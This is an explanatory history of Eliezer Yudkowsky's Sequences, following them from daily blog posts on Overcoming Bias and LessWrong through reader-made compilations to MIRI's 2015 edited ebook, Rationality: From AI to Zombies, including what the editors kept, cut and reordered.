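# How Yudkowsky's Sequences were written, compiled and republished as Rationality: From AI to Zombies

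## Writing the posts on Overcoming Bias and moving them to LessWrong, 2006 to 2009

The Sequences are several hundred essays on reasoning, science, values and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. About half originally belonged to named series of linked posts on themes such as quantum physics or the use of words, and the whole collection takes its name from those series. Most of the essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog, and later moved to LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded in early 2009. An edited book version, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in 2015.

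Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote the essays while working for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that aimed to build a self-improving AI friendly to humans. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the institute's founding to July 2000. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published the book under that name. Robin Hanson, the other main author on Overcoming Bias, is an economist at George Mason University who works on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

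Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. A notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described it as a public forum and part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The site's *About* page gave its theme as how to move beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. An early snapshot of the site listed 21 contributors, and a few dozen people eventually wrote for it, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

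Yudkowsky began posting in November 2006, contributed irregularly for the first nine months, and took up daily posting only in August 2007. He reached his hundredth post that September, so at most about half of the first hundred could have come from daily posting. Short histories tend to leave out this change of pace. LessWrong's own summary, which *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011) quoted, goes straight from his first posts to the new site in February 2009. Its dates are accurate, but it suggests that he posted steadily throughout.

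On his personal website, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he posted daily from August 2007 through May 2009. In his farewell post, he gave the period as 21 months, from August 2007 through April 2009. April seems more likely to be the correct end date because he wrote the farewell post at the time, and the period is 21 months only if it ended in April.

### One post a day

Yudkowsky explained the daily rule in "Why I'm Blooking", a September 2007 post. He wrote that he suffered from "writer's molasses". A single paper took him four months of full-time work, although he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that revision caused the difference. When he thought of something as a document, he kept rereading and adjusting what he had already written, so he produced little new text. The science fiction writer James Hogan had once told him of being more productive on a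 typewriter, which allowed no tinkering before the second draft.

The daily deadline was meant to limit Yudkowsky's revising, as a typewriter would. He tried to finish each post within an hour, or at most three, and began to feel a need to publish the post instead of improving it further, which he considered a good thing. The first real test came within weeks, when he also had to prepare two talks for the Singularity Summit on September 8 and 9. He believed that he could write only a fixed number of words per day, and that exceeding it would leave him unable to write at all the next day, so suspending the blog until after the conference seemed sensible. He decided to attempt both anyway. He lost sleep and skipped exercise, but he kept up the daily posts.

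A "blook" is a book edited from blog posts, and by "blooking" Yudkowsky meant publishing the book's raw material as posts first. He promised nothing and openly wondered whether he would manage to produce all the material or edit it into chapters afterwards. One commenter thought the method had produced the economist Tyler Cowen's worst book; another replied that it had worked well for the linguists of the blog Language Log. On his website Yudkowsky later called the experiment "a smashing success", but he was referring to his hypothesis that he could write faster by requiring himself to publish daily, not to whether the results would make a good book.

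The rule affected the texts in ways that every later editor had to deal with, most obviously in their length. Most of his essays from January and February 2009 have estimated reading times of two to six minutes. Arguments too long for one day's post were spread over many. Since a reader might arrive in the middle, posts often opened with a "Followup to" line naming an earlier post, and long series ended with summaries. The series on words closed with "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong". The series on quantum physics got a full index and then four shorter guides to the same posts.

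The order of publication was also untidy. In the LessWrong Wiki's list of the 2008 posts, the series on words is interrupted by a dinner announcement, two collections of quotations and several essays on thermodynamics and probability. "The Genetic Fallacy" appeared midway through a long series on the nature of morality, but the wiki also lists it under "How To Actually Change Your Mind", a series on giving up mistaken beliefs. Some posts were hardly essays, such as the "Rationality Quotes", of which Yudkowsky had published 27 instalments by late February 2009. He revised little, having deliberately left revision for the book stage, and described the archived posts as raw material.

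### The publishing plan of March 2008

Six months later Yudkowsky had a detailed plan for turning the archive into books. He set it out in *Penguicon & Blook*, a light-hearted post that also announced his appearance at a science fiction convention and showed a joke cover his girlfriend had made. The steps were these:

1. Finish the rationality material that had to run in month-long series, which he expected to take at least two more months.
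2. Perhaps spend another month or two on series about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. His deadline for all the serial writing was August 2008.
3. Switch to shorter, self-contained posts, perhaps on four days a week.
4. Use the free days to compile related posts into ebooks of about 50 pages, or 20,000 words, keeping the short sections. He chose this size because he tended to bog down on anything as large as a book.
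5. Release the ebooks one by one through Wowio, an ebook site then open only to readers in the United States, with a small charge for readers elsewhere.
6. Combine them all in an expensive 500-page hardcover from Lulu, a self-publishing service, or somewhere similar.
7. Pick the easiest and best-liked topics for a short popular book, write an outline and a couple of chapters, and look for an agent and a publisher who believed it could be a bestseller.

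The planned ebooks and hardcover would collect the posts more or less as they stood, while the popular book would be new writing. When a commenter warned that publishers might refuse material that was already online, Yudkowsky answered that he intended a nearly complete rewrite, with less than half of the sentences previously published. He also wanted the full version to exist somewhere before he summarized it, so that he could simplify "with a clean conscience".

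A reader named Tom McCabe asked what purpose a book would serve. He argued that people close to the Singularity Institute had already read the posts, and that those who knew the blog but had not made the effort to read them would hardly understand a 600-page book better than 200 three-page posts. The general public might reason a little better after reading it, he thought, but were unlikely to help "save the world".

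Yudkowsky scolded McCabe for writing off the rest of humanity, then gave what he called his obvious ulterior motive. Seven years after publication, he hoped to hire researchers who had read the popular book as graduate students, then the big one, then a few dozen technical mathematics books. That reading would prepare them to think about Friendly AI, his term for AI with reliably benevolent goals. He hoped that hedge-fund traders who had read the same popular book as undergraduates would fund the work. He had some evidence that writing could attract recruits years later. Most of the people then joining the institute, he said, had read things he wrote ten years earlier, which he now regarded as garbage.

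McCabe did not think the precedent applied, because the older writings were mostly about transhumanism, which gave readers a much stronger reason to stay involved than a book on good reasoning would. He doubted that even Feynman's physics lectures had noticeably increased the number of physicists, and he called a printed book a "shotgun approach". Another commenter offered a counterexample of sorts: Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a long and difficult book that had drawn many excellent students to work with him.

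The two sides were partly measuring different things. McCabe said outright that he meant the share of readers who would go on to help, and he was probably right about that. But Yudkowsky's plan needed only a certain number of such people, however many others bought the book and did nothing. McCabe's stronger point was that a rewrite would take a great deal of work when readers were already learning well from the blog. Other readers replied that nobody goes back to three-year-old blog posts, and that newcomers who landed in the middle of a series probably gave up, whereas a book lets everyone start at the beginning. McCabe conceded the point about old posts.

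In November 2008, three months after his deadline, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not finished and was "way over schedule". Someone rereading the plan years later wrote "Vaporware!" in the comments.

### The move to LessWrong

That remark about the schedule comes from *Whither OB*, in which Yudkowsky asked readers what should become of the blog. Hanson planned to cut back soon, and Yudkowsky meant to stop posting daily. Overcoming Bias was getting more than a quarter of a million pageviews a month, and letting it decline seemed a waste. Yudkowsky saw three options: seven reliable authors could each write a post a week, the blog could become a community site where anyone could submit posts and readers voted on them, or it could close and leave its archive online. He leaned towards keeping the old blog with fewer posts and adding a community site beside it. The Future of Humanity Institute and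 the Singularity Institute had both offered money for software. Many commenters were relieved that there might be fewer posts, because they could not keep up, and one asked for a table of contents.

By late January 2009 the new site had a tentative name, "Less Wrong", and a design built on the source code of the discussion site Reddit. The plan was for editors to promote the best posts from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page for both. The editors changed this plan after further discussion. When a test version opened on February 26, Yudkowsky said they were just seeing what happened. On March 5 the site began to accept posts from any user with at least 20 "karma", the points that readers give by voting. By then, according to *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, the only remaining connection between the two blogs was that each listed the other's recent posts in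 its sidebar. Sources that date the founding later, such as the EA Forum ("early March 2009"), are presumably counting from March 5.

LessWrong had an active community, with more than 12,000 comments, before it had the Sequences. Yudkowsky had imported none of his old essays when the test version opened. In his progress report of late April, *Less Wrong*, he counted 113 articles on the site, 100 of them posted since March 5, which is too few to include his several hundred essays. A few days later he still expected the import to happen "Any Time Now". These dates don't quite support the usual story that the old essays were the new site's seed material from February.

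The eventual import included the essays' comment threads, so comments from 2007 and 2008 still appear under the LessWrong copies. The old Overcoming Bias addresses forwarded to the new ones, which mattered a good deal because the essays cite one another so heavily. Yudkowsky told readers not to worry if a link still pointed to the old site.

Only Yudkowsky's posts moved this way. *Robin Hanson*, a page on the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, noted that the economist Justin Wolfers's four posts from 2007 had stayed in place while Yudkowsky's redirected elsewhere, and interpreted this as a purge. Hanson replied that only Yudkowsky had asked for a transfer, and that Yudkowsky had left to build a community with better comment software. Authors on Overcoming Bias kept their own copyright, so there is little reason to doubt Hanson's account. The move split exchanges between the two men across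 two websites, with Hanson's half still on Overcoming Bias. Hanson ran the old blog as a personal one for the next three years, took on three co-bloggers in 2012, and went back to writing alone in 2013.

### "The End (of Sequences)"

Yudkowsky spent his last weeks of daily posting on a series about building communities of people who want to reason well. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, one of its final essays, he reviewed what he had covered. He had developed his techniques while working on AI, which was why so much of the material was about explaining the mind in terms of simpler parts. He had written much more about forming true beliefs than about acting effectively. The gaps he felt most were overcoming akrasia, the failure to do what one has judged best, and coordinating groups. He discussed the project's shortcomings again in the preface to the 2015 book.

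The farewell, "The End (of Sequences)", followed at the end of April. He wrote that he had not said everything he wanted to, but hoped he had said almost everything he needed to. He was stopping mainly because other people could carry on the work on rationality, while fewer could do his other work, by which he meant AI. He also felt burned out on writing. He planned to begin by cutting back to at most one post a week, and to have co-editors take over promoting posts so that LessWrong could run without him.

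He then confessed "once again" to ulterior motives. He had spent the 21 months on a bet that readers would do something, such as give money or skilled work to a cause. He said he would be glad to see them support any of several causes, including the charity evaluator GiveWell and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. But he admitted that, in deciding whether the bet was worthwhile, he had counted only the support that would go to the Singularity Institute. The inclusiveness was a pretense, though he said he had kept it up faithfully because it helped his own cause too. He had made the same recruiting argument in 2008, but now he addressed it to the people he hoped to recruit. He also brought up hedge funds again, inviting readers who worked at them to book him as a speaker before a successful book raised his price.

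Yudkowsky was no longer sure that converting the posts into "minibooks", the small ebooks of the 2008 plan, would be worth the time. LessWrong had had a wiki since March, and he thought it might serve much of the same purpose by organizing the material and making it easier to find. Some readers disagreed at once. One urged him to remix the posts into a single volume, arguing that far more people read books than blogs and that a book can be given as a present. Yudkowsky still intended to write the popular book after a short vacation and a summer of studying mathematics.

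## Organising the archive and preparing an ebook, 2009 to 2014

When Yudkowsky gave up daily posting in 2009, he hoped that LessWrong's wiki would serve much of the purpose of a book. The wiki made essays easier to find, but the essays depended on one another. Yudkowsky would use a term or notation and link to the post that explained it, and he went back to some early posts to add links to newer ones. A reader on the website could follow a link and return, but someone reading a book from front to back would often reach the link before the explanation, or find that the explanation was not in the book.

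Many of the links also led out of the named series. In September 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, published an automatic count of them in *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook*. Posts inside the series linked 22 times to "The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition" and 16 times to "Burdensome Details", but the planned book included neither post.

Other posts belonged to two series at once. "The Robbers Cave Experiment", about a 1954 study in which two groups of boys at a summer camp quickly became enemies, was in both "Politics is the Mind-Killer" and "Death Spirals and the Cult Attractor", a series on how groups turn into cults. This was fine on a wiki, where a series is only a list of links, but a book would have to print the essay twice or drop it from one series. MIRI kept it in the series on cults, in its original date order, which the editors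 thought flowed better. They made the opposite choice for "The Litany Against Gurus", which was in the same two series.

### How readers arranged the essays

The wiki grouped the essays into named series and listed four of them as "core": "Reductionism", "How to Actually Change Your Mind", "Map and Territory" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions". It also divided the series into "major" and "minor", but only by size. Bold type marked the more important essays and italics the less important ones. Two readers wrote shorter guides, one of them for people who already knew some science.

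One reader pointed out that sorting posts into series discarded some of the information about which posts relied on which, and that some of the posts left outside the series could not really stand alone. Yudkowsky had shared a graph of these dependencies in June 2008. Such a graph shows what to read before a given essay, but it allows many different reading orders. *Rationality A-Z (discussion & meta)*, LessWrong's index of posts about the essays, includes a request for the best way to read them from as late as June 2012.

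Arranging the posts by date avoided overlaps, since each post has only one date. Volunteers used this order when they began rerunning the essays on LessWrong in April 2011, one a day. *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011) explained that many people never got round to the archive because reading new blog posts was fun and going through the Sequences was work. It was also hard to start a lively discussion of a post several years old. The organisers counted 702 posts by Yudkowsky, excluding the quotation threads. They also meant to remove purely administrative posts, although "Why I'm Blooking" was rerun that August.

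Anyone could publish the day's rerun by filling in a template with a link to the old post and a summary from the wiki. If the wiki's summary was missing or poor, the organisers asked volunteers to write a better one in advance. New comments went under the rerun, not the original. The reruns lasted about two years, until spring 2013. The volunteer posting them by then planned to stop at the end of the archive and did not want to start again.

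Other readers wanted the essays on paper or on an e-reader. In November 2010 one of them wrote a program to copy the series from the site and posted the results in *Print ready version of The Sequences*. Links between essays did not work, and readers soon noticed that some essays were missing, including "Politics is the Mind-Killer". A reader who converted the files into an ebook estimated its length at 1,300 printed pages. Another thought the essays were better read on a computer with many tabs open, like Wikipedia. A second set of ebooks followed in December, but its maker left out essays hosted on Yudkowsky's own website or on Overcoming Bias, including several from "Map and Territory".

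The most complete version was Paul Crowley's *An EPub of Eliezer's blog posts* (2011), which collected everything Yudkowsky had posted up to the end of 2010, about a million words. Crowley's program repaired garbled characters and redirected old Overcoming Bias links to the copies on LessWrong. One reader, Robert Miles, calculated that a printed copy with pages the size of a Kindle screen would be 62 centimetres thick. Crowley's original joke cover had religious overtones, and a teacher who wanted to use the book in a critical thinking class objected that some people already suspected Yudkowsky of being a cult leader. Crowley replaced the cover with a more sober one.

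Readers seem to have been happy with the collection, and several thanked Crowley warmly, but nobody had selected or edited its contents. When the official book appeared in 2015, Crowley recommended reading it first because of the work that had gone into choosing and arranging the essays.

### The institute's ebook

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was working on the popular book he had planned since 2008. A commenter on *Print ready version of The Sequences* reported that Yudkowsky had finished a first draft of more than 280,000 words, including hundreds of pages of new material, and had split it into two books. The Singularity Institute's ebook of the old posts was a separate project, but readers confused it with the popular book. One asked whether the ebook was the "legendary final Rationality Book" or a temporary way to release the existing material. At the end of 2013, another was still asking what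 had happened to the version that a professional was supposed to cut to publishable length.

In June 2012 the institute called for volunteers to proofread and edit the essays and compile bibliographies, and ten had come forward by the time the organisers first reported back. Some of the work was typographical. Yudkowsky habitually typed a hyphen with a space on each side where a printed book would have a dash, and replacing them all automatically would also have changed the minus signs in his equations.

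Before it became MIRI in early 2013, the institute also asked readers which posts to add, remove or reorder. Yudkowsky would make the final changes. The organisers said they would remove duplicate chapters and put a summary of each series in the book. They had no plans for a paper version because their layout came to 2,400 pages.

In April 2013, Muehlhauser asked for title suggestions in *Help us name the Sequences ebook*. He proposed a catchy phrase followed by "The Less Wrong Sequences, 2006–2009". He included the dates because a newer series by Yudkowsky, "Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners", would have its own ebook. Commenters disliked the subtitle because "Sequences" meant nothing to anyone who had not already read them, and one person said the title sounded like a volume of a musician's autobiography. Another doubted that LessWrong readers could choose a title for outsiders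 and recommended hiring a marketing specialist. A third thought readers could at least supply ideas for Muehlhauser to test on other people.

One commenter proposed "From Zombies to Artificial Intelligence". Someone else reversed this to "From AI to Zombies", which became part of the final title two years later. Yudkowsky did not pick it at the time. His two favourites from a shortlist of six were "The Art and Science of Rationality" and "The Hard Part is Actually Changing Your Mind".

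Muehlhauser's contents list of September 2013 shows that the editors had removed some of the overlap between series. They dropped the subseries "Noticing Confusion" because "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" already contained all of it. They kept "Asch's Conformity Experiment", about people who give a plainly wrong answer because everyone around them has, in the series on cults and removed it from "Seeing with Fresh Eyes". They left "The Genetic Fallacy" in the series on morality, where it originally fell by date.

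They also added a few posts that others relied on. "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation" often refers to "Torture vs. Dust Specks", so they put "Torture vs. Dust Specks" first. That essay uses an unusual notation for enormous numbers, so they put "Pascal's Mugging", which explains the notation, before both. Yudkowsky had published the three in the same order. Date order often works well for teaching because he could only build on what he had already written.

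However, the list was unfinished. It included no changes to "Challenging the Difficult", although six of the fifteen posts the wiki lists under that name also belong to other series.

### A complete record or an introduction

In the comments on *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook*, one reader asked whether the book was meant to be a prettier, searchable copy for people who already knew the essays ("a refresher and trophy") or an introduction for new readers. If it was an introduction, the reader argued, every additional 50 pages would probably put off a significant share of them. The reader suggested moving everything unnecessary into an appendix and publishing that as a separate ebook, or dividing the essays into volumes of at most 250 pages, which would make a less intimidating Christmas present. The organisers were open to releasing particular series separately later,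 especially the one on quantum physics.

Readers had proposed more drastic changes when the institute first asked for alterations. One wanted to end the book after the series on reductionism, the view that complex things consist entirely of simpler parts, and move everything after it, including quantum physics and the nature of morality, to a companion volume. The reader argued that this later material would make the book look "kooky and weird" without improving readers enough to be worth including. The reader also wanted an editor to cut the text to about half its length and replace Yudkowsky's own vocabulary with existing academic terms.

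An organiser answered that a shorter version was planned. The Singularity Institute might publish the full text, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, might publish the shorter version with a new introduction by Yudkowsky. This would have satisfied both sides, but it also let the institute leave the hardest cuts to someone else.

Another reader defended the controversial parts, saying that quantum physics and morality had first drawn them to LessWrong and might get people talking about the book. Someone with access to the site's visitor statistics offered some evidence. On most of the pages where newcomers arrived, 80 or 90 percent left without clicking on anything else. Among the pages where fewer than 60 percent left, the index to the quantum physics series had more visits than any other page from the Sequences. I doubt this settles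 much, since people who arrive at a page about quantum physics probably wanted to read about it, unlike someone given the book as a present.

The quantum physics series, which at about 118,000 words was as long as a book, drew the most detailed complaints. Yudkowsky's examples use half-silvered mirrors, which reflect half of the light and let the rest through, and he simplified how they shift the light's phase. At least one expert had dismissed the whole series because of this simplification. A commenter suggested adding a note that the mirrors were special, since the real mathematics would make the explanation much harder to follow.

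Other readers objected to Yudkowsky's advocacy of the many-worlds interpretation, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. One wanted to move the advocacy to an appendix and keep only the uncontroversial explanations. Another, who had just read most of the 2006 to 2009 posts in three days, thought about 25 of the physics posts could be left for a separate ebook, because the rest of the Sequences did not depend on them.

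Readers also argued over individual essays. In "Bayesian Judo", Yudkowsky describes beating a religious man in an argument about AI. One atheist wanted it removed, saying that its reasoning was hasty and its tone would scare off believers. "The Simple Truth", a long allegory about a shepherd who counts sheep with pebbles, was due to open the book. Critics found it meandering, and one had seen his wife give up on the Sequences there. They proposed moving it to an appendix or opening with "The Useful Idea of Truth", but that essay belonged to the newer series that Muehlhauser was saving for another ebook. Defenders of "The Simple Truth" liked its memorable answer to philosophical confusion, and one often sent it to newcomers.

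At the other extreme, a reader wanted the whole book in roughly date order, "with just the worst stuff cut out", and felt uneasy about losing any post that others often cited. The reader who had spent three days on the archive gave less weight to citations, arguing that "The Ultimate Source", an essay on free will, had 13 links from inside the series, but that these were passing mentions and nobody needed the essay to follow the others. This seems right, because Muehlhauser's count measured how often Yudkowsky cited a post, which is a poor guide to whether a reader has to know it.

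### Proofreading 340 chapters

In December 2013 MIRI asked for proofreaders in *Karma awards for proofreaders of the Less Wrong Sequences ebook*. The working title was now "The Hard Part is Actually Changing Your Mind", one of Yudkowsky's two favourites. The organisers said the book contained basically all of the series, reorganised to flow better, with far less quantum physics. One proofreader counted 340 chapters and more than 2,000 pages, and estimated half a million words. A commenter replied that a professional editor would cut at least 100,000 words.

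Volunteers logged their hours on Youtopia, MIRI's volunteer website, and received 30 LessWrong karma points per hour. Some users disliked this because karma was supposed to reflect the quality of what people wrote. One compared the scheme to a church that gives more standing to members who do its work. Others answered that karma made little difference to anyone who already had a few hundred points.

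The institute had earlier told proofreaders to correct only spelling, punctuation and minor grammar. The text they received had already been edited more heavily. A volunteer translating the essays into Slovak compared one chapter with the original post and found rephrased sentences and reordered paragraphs, which he thought were improvements. He also found many leftovers from the blog. Chapters still opened with "Followup to" lines. These often named the chapter just before, and at least three named posts that were not in the book.

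The organisers could not give a release date because it depended almost entirely on how much work the volunteers did. More volunteers might not have helped much. A former MIRI proofreader later said that most volunteers' comments were poor, and that picking out the valid corrections took as long as proofreading the whole text without them. Many of the errors were inconsistencies of style, such as hyphenation, which a volunteer reading a single chapter could not notice.

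## Rationality: From AI to Zombies, 2015: what was kept, cut and reordered

MIRI published the official ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, on March 12, 2015. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, edited it, wrote six introductions and rearranged the essays to be read from front to back. In *Announcement* (2015), a LessWrong post from shortly before the release, Bensinger said that nearly all the new material was his, with ideas from MIRI staff and volunteers. The organiser of a LessWrong reading group on the book went further, calling him "editor & co-author" in *Rationality Reading Group*. Yudkowsky described a smaller role in his preface, writing that Bensinger had reorganised the posts as much as he could without trying to rewrite them all, though he had rewritten a bit.

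Bensinger said that a LessWrong user called shminux had suggested the title. The zombies are philosophers' hypothetical beings, physically identical to people but without consciousness. Bensinger explained that people might otherwise expect a self-help book or an academic text, and that MIRI wanted readers who were interested in a wide range of weird intellectual topics, or at least tolerated them. The other titles had hidden either the book's subject or its breadth. While MIRI was planning the ebook, some readers had worried that its odder subjects would deter outsiders, but the title puts those subjects on the cover.

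MIRI timed the release to the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, due two days later. The novel was Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. One commenter had wanted the ebook to come out a day after the last chapter, because Yudkowsky might never again have many of those readers' attention. Another worried that going straight from one enormous Yudkowsky book to the next might feel overwhelming. Bensinger acknowledged the problem but still thought it was a good time to spread the word.

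The ebook ran to about 1,800 pages and 600,000 words. On MIRI's website people could pay what they liked, including nothing, while Amazon charged $4.99, of which MIRI received about $3.50. MIRI released the book under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the author, avoid commercial use and share adaptations on the same terms. When a commenter asked whether a paid course could use the essays, Bensinger replied that the licence was deliberately ambiguous about such cases and offered to settle them by email.

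### Six books and twenty-six sequences

The ebook contains 333 of Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2006 to 2009, as Bensinger explained in his release post, *Rationality* (2015). It also has five older essays from Yudkowsky's personal website, Bensinger's six introductions and Yudkowsky's preface. Bensinger divided the posts into 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, and grouped these into six books:

| Book | Sequences | Subject |
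|---|---|---|
| I. *Map and Territory* | A–D | Belief, evidence and explanation, based on the Bayesian idea of adjusting how strongly one believes something as evidence comes in |
| II. *How to Actually Change Your Mind* | E–K | Why people defend what they already believe, and how to stop |
| III. *The Machine in the Ghost* | L–N | Evolution, minds, goals and the use of words |
| IV. *Mere Reality* | O–T | Science and the physical world |
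| V. *Mere Goodness* | U–W | Human values and ethics |
| VI. *Becoming Stronger* | X–Z | Yudkowsky's own philosophical mistakes, self-improvement and groups of people who want to reason well |

The older essays serve as interludes. "The Simple Truth", the shepherd allegory that some readers had disliked as an opening, now comes at the end of Book I, according to Bensinger and Elo's *Map and Territory (Sequence)*. By then readers have met the ideas about belief that it illustrates, an order that one of the 2013 commenters had suggested would work better. "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", which other commenters had asked for, comes with Book V.

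Bensinger's main reason for the new arrangement was that the old Sequences had no standard reading order, which he called one of the most common complaints about them. He compared their structure to a "complicated, looping web". He wrote that MIRI had checked the contents for continuity, and that readers could still jump between essays but no longer needed to for basic comprehension. When someone asked for an appendix listing the essays by date, Bensinger said he would like to add one to a later version. He expected the new order to work better than reading the same essays chronologically.

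The new order was probably much better than the old one, but readers found that some of the old difficulties remained for beginners. One pointed out that the text still had links to later chapters, which a newcomer could either ignore, missing the reference, or follow and then struggle to get back. The same reader noticed that "New Improved Lottery", about 15 percent of the way through, used the term "probability distributions", which had not been explained earlier.

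### What MIRI added and removed

Of the book's 333 posts, 58 had never officially belonged to a named series, so the other 275 came from the old series. Bensinger said that 105 posts were removed, which means the old series had held about 380 posts and lost a little over a quarter of them. The total of 380 is approximate because the 105 comes from the announcement, and Bensinger did not repeat it in the release post. The book has a little under half of the 702 posts that the organisers of the LessWrong reruns had counted.

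The changes planned in the September 2013 contents list were far smaller. It kept the series on quantum physics, the nature of morality and "Fun Theory" unchanged. By December, the proofreaders' text had much less quantum physics and about as many chapters as the finished book. This suggests that MIRI made many of the cuts that autumn, although it could have swapped essays later without changing the number of chapters.

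For the book's opening, MIRI merged and expanded two old series, "Map and Territory" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", into four new sequences that give more attention to cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgment. Bensinger named one of them "Noticing Confusion", bringing back a name the 2013 editors had dropped. Read the Sequences' *Book I Map And Territory*, part of a web copy of the book, lists ten essays in that sequence, mostly about evidence, and sixteen under "Mysterious Answers", many of them about explanations that explain nothing.

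In 2013, a commenter on *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook* had proposed nearly this order: a little of "Map and Territory", a crash course on biases, a modified "Mysterious Answers", and then "How to Actually Change Your Mind". The commenter argued that the early essays discuss human irrationality at length, which makes little sense to a reader who has not seen any examples. This is a good reason for bringing the biases forward, though Bensinger gave none of his own.

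Four of the 26 sequences were almost completely new groupings of old posts. Two of the four must be "Fake Preferences" and "Quantified Humanism", because Bensinger had announced two new sequences on ethics alongside a shortened version of the old one, and Book V has only three sequences. The other two appear to be "Fragile Purposes" and "Lawful Truth", since the rest seem to draw on older series.

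Bensinger described the added posts only as important ones that nobody had sorted before. Some had been on MIRI's 2013 list of posts that the series often linked to but did not include. The book includes "Burdensome Details", one of the most cited, and "Fake Morality", which had only three links from the series and appears under "Fake Preferences" in the LessWrong Wiki's *Mere Goodness*. Readers can now follow references to these posts without leaving the book.

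Bensinger described the quantum physics series, which had drawn the most detailed complaints in 2013, as "heavily reordered and heavily shortened". One reader had suggested leaving out the more technical posts until someone could replace Yudkowsky's quick pencil drawings. One critic had asked MIRI to move many-worlds to an appendix, but it did not. Bensinger named the shortened version "Quantum Physics and Many Worlds".

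Bensinger used the same words for the changes to the series on morality, most of which became "Value Theory". *Value Theory* on Read the Sequences describes its subject as the obstacles to a new theory of value and some features such a theory should have. "Fake Preferences" comes before it and covers failed theories, while "Quantified Humanism" comes after it and covers how to apply a theory to everyday moral intuitions and decisions. The new arrangement makes Book V look more like a textbook than the old series did, which followed the order in which Yudkowsky worked through the problem on the blog.

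The book kept "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps", a fable about creatures who care only about whether a heap has the right number of pebbles, which for them means a prime number. The ebook's cover shows a heap of stones. Readers began counting them within hours of the release and got nine or ten, neither of which is prime, so one commenter said the cover was incorrect.

The book dropped most of two other series. "Fun Theory" is about what would make life in a very good future worth living, and "Ethical Injunctions" is about moral rules that people should keep even when breaking them seems for the best. Bensinger wrote that the two new sequences on ethics and the modified series on morality would replace them. The 2013 list had no heading for "Ethical Injunctions", so MIRI may have decided to leave that one out earlier.

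MIRI also left the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to a separate ebook. They had argued in a long series of posts about "foom", the idea that a generally intelligent AI might improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both sides, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, selected comments, a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. Reprinting the exchange was therefore unnecessary, and a collection of Yudkowsky's posts alone would have included only half of it. One reader took Crowley's complete ebook for the official Sequences until noticing that Hanson's side of the debate was missing.

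In the announcement, Bensinger had promised more details about the changes once the ebook was out, but the release post added little. He listed seven sequences that he had "substantially expanded, shrunk, or rearranged" without saying which he had done to each, and he did not explain the cuts to quantum physics, morality, "Fun Theory" or "Ethical Injunctions". He also did not say who had the final word, although the organisers had told readers earlier that it would be Yudkowsky. Length is a more plausible motive for the cuts than embarrassment, since the institute's early layout had come to 2,400 pages.

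### Yudkowsky's preface

Yudkowsky spent much of his preface, dated February 2015, on what he had done wrong. He wrote that "Oops" is the sound people make when they improve their beliefs, and that finding no mistakes in his six-year-old work would mean he had learned nothing since.

Yudkowsky ranked five mistakes by size. The largest was concentrating on theory without realising that the hard part of learning to reason well is working out how to practise it. The second was choosing big, impressive-sounding problems as examples when he could have helped people with everyday life. He thought the same laws apply to both, but that people find it harder to practise on things far away from them. He had also written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action, a gap he had already noticed in 2009.

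His fourth mistake was poor organisation. He should have set up a wiki much earlier and made the posts easier to read in sequence. This was the only mistake he said the book could correct, and he credited Bensinger with correcting it as far as possible. He referred readers to the Center for Applied Rationality for help with practice.

The fifth was rudeness. Yudkowsky had called ideas stupid, though he had tried to discuss them first. In 2009 he thought it might be useful for some people to show open contempt for homeopathy, because courtesy can suggest that nobody will lose status by believing in it. In 2015 he still saw some truth in this and believed that his harshness had helped some readers. But he had come to worry more about building communities that mock unpopular outsiders, and he said he would now write more courteously.

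Yudkowsky's preface is unusually frank about flaws that the new edition did not fix. Rearranging the essays could not turn theory into exercises, and replacing his examples throughout would have meant rewriting much of the book. He ended by saying that the essays still seemed "better than nothing".

### Readers' criticisms and Bensinger's replies

One of the most detailed criticisms came from a LessWrong reader who had once raced through the posts and now wanted to buy the book for other people. After rereading it, the reader decided that the book would probably do nothing for those people and might make a later attempt harder. The reader thought that someone who already admired Yudkowsky would appreciate all the "oops" in the preface, but a stranger might conclude only that the author made a lot of mistakes. The reader concluded that Bensinger and Yudkowsky, despite a lot of work, were still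 "preaching to the choir".

Bensinger's general introduction opens by explaining biased samples with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. One reader found this ironic, since Yudkowsky had just apologised for abstract examples. The reader suggested counting people at the entrance to a university where seven in ten students are women. Counting outside a mostly male physics department instead would give a biased sample.

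Bensinger agreed that the introduction needed a better hook. He had chosen the urn because Yudkowsky returns to it in later essays, and because the introduction had to replace three early posts on bias and probability that were not in the book. These are reasonable grounds for explaining the urn somewhere, but they don't require opening with it. Bensinger said he would welcome a more interesting example.

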